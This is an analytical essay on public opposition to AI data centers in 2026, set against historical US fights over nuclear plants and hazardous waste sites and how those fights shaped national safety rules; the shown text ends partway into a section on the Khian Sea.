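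Masley admits that this conclusion suits someone who has spent years correcting claims about AI's environmental impact. His account also relies on what people are aware of, and people can be quicker to pass on a story about water because they already dislike AI. Still, beliefs about local harm did change as opposition grew. Meyer (2026) reports in *The Backlash to the Boom* that the share of Americans who said new data centers had helped raise power prices went from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026.

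### Does worry about AI predict opposition?

In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If growing fear of AI were behind the backlash, that share should have risen too.

That result does not rule out a steady dislike of AI as a cause. Someone who already distrusted AI in March may have learned in May that they could vote against a data center, and turned against data centers without changing their view of AI.

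Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is more informative. Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Opposition to data centers hardly differed, at 64% and 60%. If pessimism about AI made a person 40 percentage points more likely to oppose a data center, the 25-point gap in pessimism should produce a 10-point gap in opposition, but the gap was only four points. Age could be hiding part of the effect, because adults under 30 are the most opposed to data centers and may also use AI more.

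A direct test would survey people on both their worry about AI and their beliefs about local effects, then check whether worry about AI still predicts opposition among people with the same beliefs about local effects. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, which measured beliefs about local effects but not worry about AI. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That relationship shrank by about half after Ansolabehere accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

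He did not include attitudes to AI among those factors, so his results cannot show whether they matter. The strong link between quality-of-life concerns and opposition is also hard to interpret, because people who think a data center would make their community a worse place to live have almost said that they oppose it. The survey predates most of the backlash, and its respondents were almost evenly divided on data centers.

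### Support for AI regulation, by party

Most Americans want more AI regulation, whether or not anyone mentions data centers. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. The 68% share did not change between spring and summer, so the sharp rise in opposition to data centers had not yet increased demand for AI rules.

Majorities in both parties hold each view, though Democrats hold both more widely.

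| Share agreeing (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% |

A national pause on data centers also has majority support in both parties. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports that 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans backed one in its May poll of 4,118 registered voters. But Gallup found that Democrats are more likely to strongly oppose a local data center, at 56% compared with 39% of Republicans.

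These figures leave open how many people hold both views. If 61% of adults oppose local data centers and 68% want more AI regulation, the overlap could be anywhere from 29% to 61% of adults. The minimum overlap is 12% among Republicans and 49% among Democrats. A campaign that tried to turn opposition to data centers into support for AI rules might therefore find far fewer Republicans to recruit than the percentage holding each view separately suggests.

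The questions about regulation are also broad. Annenberg's respondents were most pessimistic about AI's effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs. Someone who wants rules on those subjects may have no opinion about how a company tests whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons.

### What would satisfy opponents

If most opponents mean what they say, developers and officials can settle many disputes without regulating AI models. They can move a noisy building farther from homes, use a cooling system that needs less water, or charge the data center for the power lines it requires. Residents angry about secrecy may want published contracts and earlier hearings. Heatmap reports that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker responded this way, announcing a pause in tax breaks for data centers and asking the legislature to regulate their water use, energy use and nondisclosure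 agreements.

Electricity costs also have an obvious national remedy. President Trump has announced a pledge under which technology companies would build their own power plants for their data centers. In a poll by the Rainey Center, an advocacy group, 56% of voters supported the pledge after hearing a favorable description of it, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding.

Money might also reduce opposition. In the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the median person who did not already support a local data center said a one-time tax rebate of $10,000 would win them over, although 22% wanted more than $1 million.

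Concessions may not work as well as these answers suggest. People who expect developers to break promises may not believe an offer of cheaper power. And if Ansolabehere is right that a general judgment about quality of life matters most, fixing one problem may not change that judgment. Masley at first cited a survey as showing that support rose 31 points when voters learned a data center would recycle its water. He withdrew the point after a reader noted that 31% of people had become more supportive, most of whom may only have moved from strong to mild opposition.

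Concessions of this kind offer nothing to people who object to AI itself. Gallup's figures put 14% to 27% of opponents in this group, and 71% of Americans oppose a local data center, so the group is roughly 10% to 19% of adults. That is too few to win a local ballot measure without allies. The share who named AI safety as a reason is at most that large, because the figure includes every kind of complaint about AI. Masley finds that very few of the written answers resemble the concerns of AI safety advocates.

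## How did fights over nuclear plants change national safety rules?

Around 1970, opponents of American nuclear plants argued mostly about local harms, much as opponents of data centers do now. They complained about the warm water that plants returned to rivers and bays and the radioactivity that plants released in normal operation. Many also feared a catastrophic accident but had no evidence that would stand up at a hearing. By the end of 1973, outside scientists had supplied that evidence, and the federal government had adopted a binding rule on one of the worst kinds of reactor accident.

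No siting conflict better supports the view that local resistance leads to national safety rules than the fights over nuclear plants. But later resistance to the plants had the opposite effect. When local and state governments used emergency planning rules to keep finished reactors closed, federal regulators rewrote the rules to stop them.

### Warm water and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and decided which reactors were safe enough to run. A utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it. Neighbors who objected could become intervenors, parties with a legal right to contest the license before a hearing board.

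In Maryland, a utility was building two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay. Local opponents formed a committee and argued that the AEC was ignoring the plant's effects on the bay. They relied on a new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which had required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions since January 1970. Until shortly before the case, the AEC had evaluated only radiation, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971).

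A federal appeals court ruled for the committee on 23 July 1971. *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) held that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and consider only the issues that intervenors raised, but had to examine environmental effects itself at every stage. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark Decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) noted that the ruling implicitly put every other federal agency on notice.

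The AEC stopped licensing for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The committee had changed how the government reviewed every reactor in the country, but the plant it opposed received a license in 1974 and began producing power in 1975.

### How a doubt about one reactor became a national question

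In the spring of 1971 Dan Ford, an economist in his twenties at Harvard, read that the public had 30 days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He and allies from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group based at MIT, filed a petition hours before the deadline. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe what happened next in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter of their 1974 book on scientists in politics.

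By then, utilities and the AEC had partly addressed the local complaints. Utilities had begun installing cooling towers and ponds that cost millions of dollars. The AEC had proposed stricter limits on routine radioactive releases after John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists from one of its own laboratories, testified about cancer risks at licensing hearings. UCS raised a different issue, which it had learned about from opponents of reactors around Lake Michigan.

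A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because fission products keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core with new water within a minute or so. Otherwise the fuel can melt through the steel vessel that holds it and release a huge amount of radioactivity. The AEC had relied almost entirely on computer calculations to show that these systems would work. In late 1970 its testing station in Idaho tested a small model, and the escaping steam carried the emergency water out through the break.

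The AEC responded with interim criteria for emergency cooling on 29 June 1971. Every reactor operating or awaiting a license could meet them. The UCS scientists then looked for weak assumptions in the calculations and found that the AEC had assumed the fuel rods would keep their shape. In experiments at Oak Ridge, another AEC laboratory, rods had swollen and ruptured hundreds of degrees below the temperature the criteria allowed. Swollen rods can block the channels that carry cooling water.

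Intervenors took this argument to hearings on several reactors. At Indian Point 2, on the Hudson River above New York City, Ford questioned witnesses in November 1971. The next month the hearing board told the AEC that it seriously doubted that the criteria were technically or legally valid. Other boards could have reached the same view, leaving utilities with billions of dollars' worth of finished but idle reactors.

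The AEC had already announced that it would settle the matter for all reactors in one national hearing. It first wanted the hearing to be only advisory. After negotiating with the intervenors' lawyers, it agreed to base its decision on the evidence presented there and to allow cross-examination, but it refused to let them subpoena documents or witnesses, which intervenors could do in local hearings. Sixty citizens' groups from around the country formed the Consolidated National Intervenors, with UCS as their technical arm, according to the foreword to Ford and Kendall (1974). Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, did most of the analysis.

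### What the hearing uncovered

The hearing opened in January 1972. The intervenors faced the AEC's regulatory staff, all four American reactor manufacturers and a group of 18 utilities. Their one great advantage was that many of the AEC's own experts agreed with them.

The intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released most of the internal memos he wanted. In one, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the AEC staff had warned four weeks before the interim criteria came out that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors. Another staff member, Norman Lauben, testified that a 20% change in one variable could mean an approved system would fail to prevent a meltdown. The head of the AEC's task force disagreed, then conceded under questioning that Lauben understood that subject better than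 he did. An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his reservations.

Cross-examination also revealed why the public had heard so little of this. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that the AEC had forced his laboratory to cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, accepted the word "censoring" when Cherry suggested it. Rosen and Haire both lost their posts, although the AEC denied punishing Haire for his testimony.

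Kendall told the hearing that the experts had the knowledge but nobody heard them. UCS needed access to people who knew more about reactors than the AEC did, though it did not need that knowledge itself. It also needed a forum where officials had to answer its lawyer's questions.

The commissioners announced their decision on 28 December 1973. The resulting rule, section 50.46 of the federal reactor regulations, set a maximum temperature of 2,200°F, down from an interim 2,300°F, for the metal tubes around the fuel after a loss of cooling water. It also limited how much of the metal could oxidize and required each utility to show that its core would stay in a shape that water could cool.

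This national standard was binding but modest. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic" because the AEC still lacked experiments showing that the systems would work. In autumn 1972, while the hearing was still under way, the AEC had told its local boards to ignore the cooling question and go ahead with licensing 17 plants. Primack and von Hippel report that Kendall came to see the national hearing as a way to take the issue out of local hearings. A federal appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 reactors or reduce their power (*Nader v. NRC*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Pilgrim ran from 1972 to 2019, and Indian Point 2 ran until 2020.

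The AEC might have tightened its criteria anyway. Colmar had spotted the problem by February 1970, and the AEC's independent advisory committee had asked for realistic tests for years. The intervenors' contribution was an enforceable rule based on public evidence. Without them, the staff who objected would have had nobody to tell, and the interim criteria would probably have lasted longer.

Doubts about safety could spread from one reactor site to the whole country because each reactor's hearing had to decide whether that reactor was safe, and one agency set the standard for all of them. Neither is true of data centers, so even if a witness proved to a county board that a developer's safety tests were worthless, the board would usually have no legal reason to act.

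### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The hearing damaged the AEC's reputation as a regulator. In May 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw's office, and Shaw resigned within weeks. These changes did not solve a larger problem. Ford had testified that the law itself divided the AEC's loyalties by requiring it both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it.

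In October 1974, Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act, which assigned nuclear safety and development to separate agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a new research agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development.

Local opponents deserve only part of the credit for the reorganization. President Nixon had proposed it in 1973 mainly to put energy research in a single agency, and the oil embargo that autumn made energy supply urgent. The intervenors had given Congress good reasons to separate the regulators from the promoters of nuclear power, but they had not created the political demand for a new energy agency.

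### Shoreham and Seabrook

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and officials improvised advice to the public about whether to leave. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of every reactor. Before licensing a new plant, the NRC had to find reasonable assurance that people could and would be protected, and it relied on state and local governments' plans to do so.

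The rule gave those governments leverage because a county that could not declare a reactor unsafe could still refuse to write or take part in an evacuation plan. The NRC recognized this risk when it adopted the rule, and in 1980 Congress allowed it to consider a utility's own plan instead. But for several years, nobody knew whether a utility's plan would be enough if the police and school districts named in it said they would not cooperate.

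In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, New York, concluded that no plan could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant, on the north shore of Long Island, because residents east of the plant would have to drive toward it to leave the island. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. In 1986 Massachusetts Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit evacuation plans for six towns near the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire. Mass protests by the Clamshell Alliance, which later split over tactics, had already failed to stop that reactor.

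| | Shoreham, New York | Seabrook, New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|
| Early cost estimate | About $75 million | About $1 billion for two reactors |
| Construction permit | 1973 | 1976 |
| Government that refused to plan | Suffolk County (1983), then New York State | Massachusetts (1986) |
| Full-power license | April 1989 | March 1990 |
| Final cost | Between $5.5 billion and $6 billion | Roughly $6.5 billion for one reactor |
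| Outcome | Closed without ever selling power commercially | Operating since 1990 |

In November 1987, the NRC changed its rule for cases where a state or county refused to take part in emergency planning. It could now evaluate the utility's plan on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency and generally follow that plan. The assumption was reasonable, because few governors would abandon people near a leaking reactor. The change also meant that states and counties could no longer block a plant by refusing to take part. A federal appeals court upheld the new rule in 1988, and the NRC licensed both plants.

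Even so, the delay was expensive. Seabrook's lead owner went bankrupt in January 1988 while the plant's finished reactor waited for a license. The second reactor was never finished.

Shoreham closed even though the federal government was willing to license it. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, faced ruin unless New York let it raise electricity prices. Under a 1989 agreement, the company sold the plant to the state for $1 and the state allowed a series of rate increases. Long Island customers therefore paid for most of a reactor they never used. Federal regulators, who had already taken away the county's influence over safety planning, could not take away the state's power over rates.

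### Why states may refuse a plant for its cost but not its danger

The Supreme Court had drawn this line in April 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. A 1976 California law barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste. The utility argued that federal law overrode the ban.

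All nine justices upheld California's ban, but on narrow grounds. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants, while states keep their traditional authority over the need for a plant, its cost and land use. California said its purpose was economic, since a reactor with nowhere to send its spent fuel might have to shut down and leave customers with the bill. The Court accepted that purpose. A ban based on fear of radiation would have intruded on federal authority, as would a state rule on how to build or run a reactor.

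Two justices disagreed in part and thought a state should also be free to refuse nuclear power for safety reasons. The distinction is also easy to get around, because a legislature worried about accidents can justify its law with findings about cost. In 2019, when the Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, three justices in the majority rejected any inquiry into legislators' motives.

The decision allowed California to keep new reactors out, and no company has begun building one there since 1976. It gave California no authority over the safety of reactors elsewhere, or even of those already in the state. If Congress divides authority over AI the same way, states could keep refusing data centers because of power costs and land use while losing the right to enforce laws such as SB 53.

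### Did opponents stop the building of reactors?

American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, then ordered no more for about three decades. The timing suggests that causes other than opposition to nuclear power came first, although both opponents and supporters often attribute the halt to that opposition.

Utilities had planned for electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate, and many planned plants were no longer needed. Orders for nuclear plants collapsed and utilities began canceling projects several years before the Three Mile Island accident. They also canceled coal plants, which had met much less organized resistance.

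Costs were rising at the same time. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2008 that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. High interest rates made this worse because a reactor earns nothing until it runs. A utility that borrowed $4 billion at 12%, a plausible rate in the early 1980s, would owe $480 million a year in interest while it waited for a license.

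Regulation was one cause of the rising costs, especially after Three Mile Island, when the NRC required changes to plants that were already half built. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of that extra work resulted from safety rules, and some from poor management and repeated design changes.

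Under these conditions, intervenors could raise a company's costs by causing delays. A two-year delay that would have been an annoyance in 1965 could threaten a company's survival in 1984. Intervenors had the most effect on plants that were already in financial trouble, so it is hard to separate their influence from the effect of the trouble itself. Shoreham is one of the few cases where local refusal clearly decided the outcome.

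The comparison suggests that the data center industry's finances deserve as much attention as the protests. Demand for computing power is growing quickly, and the largest builders are far richer than the utilities of the 1970s. A delay costs them less relative to their resources. But a company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips that soon lose their value might be almost as vulnerable to delay as a utility with an idle reactor.

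### Why some countries kept building

Political scientists and sociologists who compared countries in the 1980s and early 1990s found that the strength of a country's protest movement did not fully explain how much nuclear power it built.

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares the United States, West Germany, France and Sweden on how open each political system was to new demands and how capable it was of carrying out its policies.

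| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Weakly | Better access to decisions, then stalemate over construction |
| West Germany | Less so | Weakly | Confrontation, delays and a new Green party |
| France | No | Strongly | Confrontation, with little effect on policy |
| Sweden | Yes | Strongly | A referendum in 1980 and a limit on the number of reactors |

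American opponents of nuclear plants worked through hearings, courts and state governments because those were open to them. With power divided this way, they could block plants more easily than they could change national energy policy. This fits the core cooling hearing, where they won better procedures and a modest standard while the AEC kept issuing licenses. But Kitschelt's categories are broad, and he compares four countries, each with a different combination, so almost any difference between the countries could explain the results equally well.

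James Jasper gave protest a smaller role in *Nuclear Politics* (1990), which covers the United States, Sweden and France. The three countries had similar nuclear plans before 1973 and diverged afterwards, and he argued that struggles among officials and managers mattered most. In France, engineers who believed in the technology controlled the state-owned utility and the ministries, and they overrode economists who doubted that the country needed so many reactors. In the United States, people who judged reactors by their costs and benefits had more influence, and the costs of new plants came to outweigh the benefits. In Sweden, party politics made the debate more about morality and led to a referendum.

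Christian Joppke's *Mobilizing Against Nuclear Energy* (1993) compares West Germany with the United States. German opponents faced a government that gave them few ways to influence policy, and many came to see nuclear power as a symbol of everything wrong with the state. Their movement fed into the Green party, which later helped write the law that phased out nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. American opponents worked more often as lawyers, experts and single-issue campaigners, and much of their movement faded after the plants they were fighting were finished or cancelled.

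The three accounts differ on how much protest mattered, but none supports the idea that enough local anger produces national restraint. The American movement left detailed rules but no lasting party. The German movement took longer and lost many early fights, but it eventually ended the industry, with a party in government to pass the law. American opponents of data centers have no such party, even though voters in both parties share their view.

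### What is left of the rules in 2026

Most of the rules won in the 1970s lasted about 50 years, through changes of government and long periods when few people paid attention to reactors. They are now under the most serious pressure since the NRC began.

In 2024 Congress passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to consider the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which ordered a complete revision of the agency's regulations. Another order signed that day promotes reactors as a source of power for AI data centers at federal sites, so the data center construction that local groups oppose is also part of the case for loosening nuclear rules.

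A letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gives the scale as 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. In late October, when much of this was still only proposed, the NRC finalized a rule that Hale (2026) called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*.

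The core cooling rule has held up best. The NRC relaxed it in 1988 by letting utilities use more realistic calculations, but kept the temperature limit. In July 2025 it rejected a petition for new rules on the loss of cooling water, according to PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025). But companies are gaining ways around such rules. Under a licensing path that the NRC completed in March 2026, new kinds of reactor don't need exemptions from requirements designed for water-cooled ones. A broader proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let any applicant suggest alternatives to prescriptive requirements. If that includes the cooling limits, companies could ask to replace them.

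The same proposal would remove most of what made the emergency planning rule useful at Shoreham, leaving counties almost no leverage from refusing to plan. Applicants would no longer have to submit state and local response plans, only coordinate with those governments and describe how they did so. The planning zone, now about 10 miles, could shrink to as little as 2 miles. For reactors below 300 megawatts of heat, or roughly 100 megawatts of electricity, it could end at the plant's fence. The NRC argues, with evidence for both points, that the 10-mile zone is more cautious than necessary and that a needless evacuation can itself kill people.

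Stricter limits on routine radiation followed the hearings of 1969 to 1971 and grew into a general principle that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when those doses are already below the legal maximum. The Associated Press's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports that the NRC now wants to replace this 50-year-old principle with fixed dose thresholds. The letter to the chairman raises particular concern about this change.

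The Calvert Cliffs ruling has also weakened. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies' environmental reviews. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to limit its reviews to effects within its own statutory authority and to exempt some new reactors from detailed review. It would still have to consider the environment, but a committee like the one on Chesapeake Bay would have fewer grounds to sue.

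Opponents now have fewer rights in the hearings they used in 1971. People near a proposed reactor can still ask for a hearing, but since 2004 most of them have had no automatic right to cross-examine witnesses, which is how opponents exposed the AEC. In November 2025 the NRC completed a proposal to revise its hearing procedures again, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), and the revision later took effect. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for hearings that the agency must hold even when nobody objects. The advisory committee that asked for cooling tests in the 1960s will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

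The law still separates regulating nuclear power from promoting it, because only Congress can undo the 1974 act. In practice, however, the NRC has become less independent. A February 2025 order subjects its rules to White House review, and Trump removed one of its commissioners that June. The rule finalized in October lets companies support license applications with test data from reactor programs run by the energy and defense departments, but the NRC must still judge each commercial project's safety itself.

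Future rules may also lapse more easily. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026), a measure that took effect in January 2026 gives several existing regulations an expiry date of 8 January 2027 and attaches conditional expiry dates to new ones in specified circumstances. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* describes a maximum term of five years for all future regulations. If the core cooling rule had carried a five-year limit, its supporters would have had to defend it about ten times by now.

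## What did fights over waste sites produce?

A utility that lost a fight over a reactor could cancel it and generate power some other way, but a company that lost a fight over a waste site still had waste to dispose of. That pressure helped produce strict federal laws on toxic chemicals, which are still in force, but for spent reactor fuel it has led to a stalemate of almost 40 years.

### Love Canal and the Superfund law

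From 1942 to 1952 the Hooker Chemical Company buried chemical waste in Love Canal, an unused channel in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar, and a school and houses were built there. After heavy rains in 1976, chemicals began seeping into yards and basements, as Brook (1994) recounts in a review of *EcoPopulism*, sociologist Andrew Szasz's history of the movement that followed.

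Lois Gibbs, a Love Canal resident with no background in politics, went door to door asking neighbors about their health, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In August 1978 New York's health commissioner closed the local school and evacuated 240 families, and President Carter declared the first of two federal emergencies. On 11 December 1980 Congress enacted the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as Superfund. An Environmental Protection Agency official gives residents much of the credit for the law in the agency's *Love Canal Revealed National Problem Superfund Provided Solution*.

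Superfund lets the EPA clean up a dangerous site and charge the companies responsible, even if they broke no rule when they dumped the waste. A company could no longer avoid the cost by choosing a remote site or selling the land. Taxes on chemicals and oil paid for sites whose owners had disappeared.

However, the residents of Love Canal already lived on top of a waste site that had leaked, whereas other protesters were trying to stop a proposed one. The EPA estimated in 1980 that the country had about 19,000 hazardous waste sites. Later research cast doubt on the early reports of illness, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, but by then the outcry had moved Congress to act.

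### How landfill fights led to a stricter law

Superfund dealt with old sites. Congress had passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 to govern waste that companies were still producing, but there was little public pressure behind the law, and the EPA did not issue the main regulations until May 1980.

Szasz found that protests over waste were scattered before 1978, and each neighborhood had to learn everything for itself. In 1981 Gibbs founded the Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes, which connected local groups. By 1986 it also warned about factory smokestacks, hospital waste and toxins on military bases, and in 1989 it resolved to take on all environmental hazards. This clear case of scale shift took about a decade.

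Local groups also stopped nearly every new site. In 1981 a leading member of Congress, using EPA data, predicted that the country would need 50 to 125 new disposal facilities by 1985. More than a decade later, only one hazardous waste landfill, in Last Chance, Colorado, and a handful of incinerators and treatment units were operating on new sites (Gerrard, 1994, *Fear and Loathing in the Siting of Hazardous and Radioactive Waste Facilities*).

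In 1984 Congress amended the waste law to ban land disposal of a hazardous waste unless the EPA found the ban unnecessary to protect health and the environment (EPA 1984). In practice, companies had to treat most waste, for example by incinerating it, before burying it. New landfills needed two liners, a system to collect leaking liquid, and groundwater monitoring. Porter (1986), the EPA official in charge of waste, expected the yearly cost to industry to rise from $1–3 billion to about $20 billion by the 1990s.

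The amendments also contained what lawyers called "hammers." If the EPA missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards, an automatic ban would stop even treated waste from going into the ground. This gave companies a reason to want the agency to finish on time, and it completed the standards for existing wastes around the final deadline in May 1990. For wastes that the EPA later classified as hazardous, Congress set a six-month deadline but no automatic ban. The agency missed those deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund had to sue to get a schedule, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

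Local resistance was not the only cause of the 1984 law. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, by the EPA lawyers Mugdan and Adler, attributes the law's unusual detail to Congress's distrust of the EPA. Congress saw the agency as unwilling or unable to do its job, and the agency's head had resigned in 1983 in a dispute over Superfund. Mugdan and Adler also suggested that the public might worry more about toxic waste than about any other environmental problem. Congress passed no other major environmental law in those four years, so it probably acted on waste because the public was concerned, and wrote so many of the rules itself because it distrusted the EPA.

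### Did expensive disposal make the country safer?

Szasz argued that the movement cut waste through a "scissor" effect, in which national rules made disposal more expensive while local opposition made new disposal sites almost impossible to build. Companies responded by producing less waste, a change they described as voluntary. On this account, "not in my backyard" grew into national policy because refusals in enough places raised the cost of disposal everywhere, without Congress having to vote on how much waste a factory could produce.

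Disposal prices did rise steeply. In 1981, incinerator operators sometimes paid for clean waste that burned well, but by 1987 they charged at least $400 a metric ton to take it. Between 1987 and 1993, landfilling of the wastes covered by the new restrictions fell by as much as 75%. The Hoover Institution essay that reports these figures attributes much of the price increase to federal regulation but also mentions local opposition and the threat of lawsuits. Because the prices don't separate these causes, they support Szasz's general account but don't prove that local resistance was essential.

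The health benefits are less certain. One batch of the land disposal rules would cost about $240 million per cancer case avoided, according to estimates made for the EPA before the rules took effect. Those estimates probably overstate the cost, because companies could avoid some of it by producing less waste. The estimates also leave out damage to ecosystems.

Expensive disposal also encouraged illegal dumping. New York detectives posing as illegal dumpers offered to take toxic waste for $40 a barrel, when legal disposal averaged $568, and met so much competition that they had to lower their price. The essay estimates that state bans on throwing away used oil increased illegal dumping of it by 28%. Gerrard writes that refusing new sites also kept old, leaking landfills open, because nobody could open a replacement. *Public Opposition to Hazardous Waste Sites* (Wolf 1980) had already called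 local opposition a "self-defeating" approach to controlling waste nationally.

Szasz conceded that the rules had not protected health and the environment well enough, but considered society's greater knowledge of the problem a real accomplishment. Brook, who sympathized with the movement, replied that people had organized to get a safe place to live, not to improve society's knowledge. Brook also criticized Szasz for ignoring the waste that companies sent abroad.

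The laws have lasted, though not entirely intact. Superfund survived an attempt by an antiregulation Congress to gut it, according to Brookings' *Regulation, Coercion, and Popular Support* (2016). But its taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not restore them until 2021 and 2022. In the meantime, the EPA kept its powers under the law but depended mostly on ordinary congressional appropriations to clean up sites with no solvent owner.

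### Warren County and the places that could not refuse

In 1978 a contractor illegally dumped oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of North Carolina roads. The state considered more than 90 places to bury the contaminated soil and narrowed them to two, in Chatham County and Warren County, which it judged essentially equivalent. Chatham County owned its site and would not sell, and the state had no power to take county land, so the landfill went to Warren County. This history comes from *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills*, a 1983 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. In the township around the Warren site, 66% of residents were Black and 32% lived below the poverty line.

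Two lawsuits failed to stop the landfill, and in July 1982 a federal court rejected a request to block it as racially discriminatory. Between 400 and 500 protesters met the first truck that September. Police made 523 arrests over the next six weeks, according to The Exchange Project's *Warren County*. The landfill still took in 81,000 tons of soil. Residents kept up the pressure and won a say in the state's decisions about the site, according to UNC Libraries, and the state finished detoxifying the soil in 2003.

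The protest gave the environmental justice movement its national start, according to ANCHOR's *Environmental Justice*, a history written by the Department of Energy. It led to the GAO report, which found that eight southeastern states had four hazardous waste landfills not attached to an industrial plant, three of them in mostly Black areas. It also led to a 1987 United Church of Christ study, which concluded that race was the most significant factor in where hazardous waste facilities went. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address such disparities. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which he could not have done to Superfund without Congress.

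Critics of the early studies argued that companies were simply looking for cheap land, or that poorer people had moved in after a facility opened. Two national studies in the 1990s found little evidence that companies had chosen Black or poor areas, or that the population had changed after a facility opened. But Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, point out that both studies looked only at the census tract containing each facility, and many facilities are near the edge of a tract.

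In a separate national study, Mohai and Saha (2015) counted everyone living within three kilometers of a waste facility. Facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995 went to areas that were already disproportionately nonwhite and poor. Race usually still predicted where facilities opened after adjusting for property values and other social differences, although the results for the early 1990s were mixed.

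Earlier research on Michigan found that racial and economic disparities in the siting of waste facilities appeared in the 1970s and grew in the 1980s, when white communities were increasingly resisting these facilities. The timing suggests that successful resistance in some places pushed facilities toward others, though a pattern in one state cannot prove it.

### The Khian Sea and the Basel Convention

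In 1984 Gloucester County, New Jersey, closed its landfill to outside trash. The landfill had been taking more than 40% of Philadelphia's trash, and ash from the city's incinerators began to pile up after another landfill near Baltimore closed. In 1986 a contractor loaded about 15,000 tons of the ash onto a ship, the Khian Sea, bound for the Bahamas, where it was supposed to be used as fill. Jaffe, who covered the story as a reporter, describes what followed in *Garbage Barge (Khian Sea)*.

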